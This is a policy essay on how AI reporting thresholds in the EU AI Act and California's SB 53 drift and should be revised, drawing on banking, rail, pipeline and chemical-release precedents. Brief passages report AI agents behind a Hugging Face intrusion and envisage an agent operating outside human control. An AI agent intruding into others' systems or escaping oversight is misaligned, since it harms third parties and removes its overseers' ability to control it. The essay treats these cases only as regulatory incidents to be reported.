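No published study appears to have measured bunching among AI developers, and it would be very hard to do with present data. If every count in the invented example were a tenth as large, providers would have declared about 7 models just below the line, compared with about 5 predicted by the curve. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, and the real number of models near 10^25 is probably closer to this smaller count than to the original one.

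The compute figures are also mostly unavailable. The leading developers don't publish them, the European Commission hasn't released the ones it receives, and California doesn't ask for them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute was below the 10^26 threshold, but OpenAI released the model before SB 53 became law, and Epoch AI attributes the low figure to new training methods.

If bunching does appear, it may first come from how providers estimate compute. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, so a provider whose methods gave 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 could declare the lower figure without shrinking the model. The AI Office could look for this by recording which method each provider used and checking whether one method is unusually common just below the threshold.

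### Categories with no reports

A reviewer should also list the kinds of event that a law is meant to cover and ask why any of them has produced no reports. Sometimes no such event has happened, but an exemption may have removed the reports, as with surgical staplers, or companies may not have looked for the events. After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents, other developers searched and found similar incidents that, according to Matias and Zhang, nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

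A category can also stay empty because of how it is defined. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested the EU and Californian rules against hypothetical incidents and found that both usually require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or find that thieves have copied the model's weights, but never learn what happened next because the harm occurs outside its systems. The paper proposes requiring a report before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

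The gap in California is slightly larger than that analysis suggests, because the analysis quotes the wider wording of SB 53's whistleblower section instead of the definition that governs companies' reports. Lawmakers chose the narrower definition late. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments made to address opposition limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

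The emergency office's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary with no incidents would not show that AI agents caused none in 2026, because the office had already decided that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify.

### A line that inflation lowered

A threshold can become unsuitable even if its wording stays the same. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, a figure that the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. In a December 2024 report, GAO calculated that the inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The rule now covers transactions that are much smaller in real terms, such as a cash deposit from the sale of a used car.

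Banks and other institutions filed more than 15 million of these reports in 2006, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). They filed 20.8 million in fiscal 2023, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). If the threshold had risen with inflation, the number of reports would have been at least 90 percent lower in every year since 2014. According to GAO's figures, law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports.

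A much smaller increase in the threshold might remove nearly as many filings. America's Credit Unions (2024), a trade body, asked for a $30,000 threshold, which it expected to cut its members' filings by roughly 90 percent. Credit unions mostly serve households and small businesses, so the reduction at large banks could be smaller.

The case for leaving the threshold alone is that investigators can't always know in advance which report they will need. Tax investigators used bank filings in almost all their cases through fiscal 2025, as the title of CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* indicates, but those filings include banks' reports of suspicious activity as well as routine cash reports. Suspicious-activity reports also cover customers who illegally split a large sum into deposits of just under $10,000, so they give the authorities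 some view of activity below the threshold.

That article still describes the general threshold as $10,000. The main recent change was a local reduction. In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network lowered the threshold to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in 30 postal areas near the Mexican border, to look for drug cartels' money. It raised the local threshold to $1,000 when it renewed the order in September. The following month, senators introduced a bill to raise the national threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years.

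### Lines that follow costs or danger

Some regulators adjust their thresholds regularly. American railways must report a train accident if the damage to track and equipment exceeds a set amount, which the Federal Railroad Administration recalculates from wages and equipment prices. This threshold rose in small steps from $6,700 in 2005 to $10,700 in 2017. The pipeline regulator kept its threshold for damage from gas leaks at $50,000 from 1984 until 2021, then raised it to $122,000 and linked it to consumer prices. Small increases like those for railways are easier to plan for and disrupt the statistics less than a single large one.

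Inflation is a good reason to raise a threshold set in dollars, but a threshold based on danger may need to fall as scientists learn more. The Toxics Release Inventory normally applies to factories that make or process at least 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use 10,000 pounds in other ways. Starting with reporting year 2000, the Environmental Protection Agency lowered these thresholds to 100 pounds for many chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, and to 10 pounds for the most persistent, such as mercury. The threshold for dioxins is 0.1 grams. Small releases of these substances add up over time, so a threshold set at a large annual quantity would have missed them.

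SB 53 sets a $1 billion threshold for property damage and a $500 million threshold for revenue, and neither rises with inflation. At 3 percent inflation, the revenue threshold would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years. A compute threshold becomes outdated much faster.

### Keeping the numbers comparable

Report counts from before and after a threshold change can't be compared directly. Suppose California receives 12 incident reports in 2027, then drops the injury requirement and receives 60 in 2028. Reports have risen by 400 percent, but the totals don't show how much of the rise comes from the new definition. If the state finds that 14 of the 60 reports would have met the old definition, the comparable increase is from 12 to 14, or about 17 percent.

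This check is easy if each report form records the facts that the old definition depended on, such as whether anyone was hurt. When an authority raises a threshold, it has to count how many of the old reports would have met the new one, which it can do only if companies gave the actual value. A tick-box for "above 10^25" wouldn't show whether a report met a new threshold of 10^26, but a recorded value of 3.8 × 10^25 could be compared with any new threshold.

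The legislature could also keep the old threshold for a sample of companies for a year or two after the change. This costs more, but it shows the authority what the new threshold misses.

### When coverage should end

A company whose size stays close to a threshold may move in and out of a law's scope every year. Suppose a Californian frontier developer has revenue of $520 million in 2026, $480 million in 2027 and $530 million in 2028. Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, the company is a large frontier developer in 2027 and 2029 but not in 2028. In 2028 it wouldn't have to send the state summaries of risks from its internal use of models, and it wouldn't face the civil penalty for hiding an incident.

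Other laws prevent this by making it harder to leave than to enter. Under the American greenhouse-gas rules, a facility can stop reporting only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000, unless it closes the operations concerned. Under a 2005 change to the audit rules for public companies, a company whose publicly held shares had reached $75 million kept its status until their value fell below $50 million. California could require two consecutive years under $500 million before a company leaves, which would keep the invented company covered throughout. A business that had really shrunk would keep the full duties for one extra year.

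Training compute doesn't cause this problem, because a model's total can only grow. A model leaves the class only if the legislature raises the threshold or, in the EU, the Commission accepts that the model doesn't belong in it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The six-month wait is long enough to stop coverage from changing with every new set of test results.

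### Two opposite kinds of drift in AI

A fixed compute threshold covers more and more models as developers build larger ones. It also misses a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient, even before counting distillation and inference. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (range roughly 5 to 14 months).

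Suppose a legislature sets a reporting threshold at 10^25 operations, the amount used to train the leading models at the time. If training compute for leading models doubles every six months, it reaches 1.6 × 10^26 operations after two years. If training efficiency doubles every eight months, a developer can by then match the original leading models with about 1.25 × 10^24 operations.

Over two years, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would therefore have to rise 16-fold, while one meant to cover every model as capable as those it first covered would have to fall to an eighth of its starting value. The first threshold would then be 128 times the second. These growth rates are uncertain and might not last, but their directions are clear enough that technical reviewers can't choose a new number until the legislature decides what the threshold is for.

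The decision to raise a threshold should depend partly on how much the duty costs. Regulators have a good case for raising it for expensive duties, such as outside audits, because a model far behind the frontier is less likely to bring a new danger. That case is weaker for incident reporting, since a capability that was dangerous when one company had it is probably no safer when 50 companies do, and harm caused by an old or small model is still worth reporting.

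### The EU's power to amend the line

Article 51 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of legislation that the Commission adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change and requires the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

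The Commission does not appear to have used the power so far. Ansari's September 2026 comparison of compute rules still lists the threshold at 10^25. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26. On the estimates given earlier, that would remove models including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5 from the presumption of systemic risk. Their providers would no longer have to report serious incidents to the AI Office under the rules for general-purpose models unless the Commission designated the models individually.

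The change would also affect companies that modify other people's models. When such a company can't find out how much compute went into an original model with systemic risk, its own limit is a third of the threshold, which would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Raising the threshold for risk assessments but not for incident reports would avoid both effects, but it would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, because Article 51 defines a single class of models for all these duties.

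### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's scope by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It recommends to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it can't change them itself. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power in a late round of amendments.

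The argument for letting an agency revise thresholds is that it can act faster than a legislature. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) takes seriously the objections that an agency might extend the law far beyond what legislators intended or might lack the knowledge to update it well. The institute answers that predictable reviews, set procedures and consistent timelines can limit these risks. SB 53 includes predictable reviews but leaves every decision to the legislature.

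The statute gives the department three practical tests for a definition. A developer should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether the definition will cover it. Coverage should be simple to determine, and people other than the developer should be able to verify it. The table applies these tests to measures that legislators have used or considered.

| Measure | Known before training? | Simple to work out? | Can outsiders verify it? |
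|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan | Usually, except near the line | Roughly, if the company discloses something about the model or its chips |
| Group revenue | Yes, from the previous year | Yes | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts |
| Spending on AI research | Roughly, from the budget | Only with a clear definition of AI research | Not usually |
| Benchmark scores | No | Depends on the tests | Yes, by anyone who can use the model |
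| Number of users | No | Fairly | Not usually |

The three tests favour compute and revenue, which SB 53 already uses. None of the tests requires the department to ask how many dangerous models a definition misses. Benchmark scores do badly because developers learn them late, although the scores would be the best way to find a capable model trained with little compute.

The review's stated aim for the first two definitions is to cover models and developers "at the frontier", which mostly means raising the compute threshold as leading developers advance.

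For large developers, the aim is to cover "well-resourced" companies. A recent alternative for the department to consider is Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual spending on AI research is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test would include a heavily funded company with few customers, which SB 53's heavier duties don't cover. Counting only AI revenue would exclude a large retailer or bank with a small AI business. Both figures are harder for outsiders to check than total revenue.

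The department will have to make its first recommendations without a reliable count of the models above the threshold. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but also cited a projection of about 30 for 2027. California can't tell which figure is more accurate because developers don't have to declare their compute. A one-line compute declaration for each frontier model would provide the data needed for later reviews and cost the companies almost nothing.

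### Incident definitions and triage

The department's list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, although that definition has caused much more trouble in practice than the compute threshold. Legislators have had to take proposals on it from elsewhere. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes one of them, the November plan for wider reporting within 48 hours.

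The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a broader study, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), eight days before that plan. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that early decisions about which companies to cover and how to triage incident information will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They conclude that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and they also want it to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They see SB 53 as a first step whose main value is the evidence it produces for later laws.

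Michael Chen has joined the emergency office that receives the reports, and his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic.

Triage would allow a lower incident threshold, since the office could accept more reports without studying them all equally closely. It might read a report the same day if an agent was still operating outside human control or if other companies had the same weakness, and leave the rest for a monthly review. It should also read a random sample of the low-priority reports to check the sorting rule, which would otherwise become another unchecked threshold.

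Changing the law itself will take longer. If the department recommends a new compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes an ordinary bill that year, the new threshold takes effect in January 2028. At the growth rate assumed above, the largest training runs will by then be four times as big as when the department recommended it. The legislature could allow for this growth by setting the threshold several years ahead, for example with a published increase each January, so that developers would still know their duties before training.
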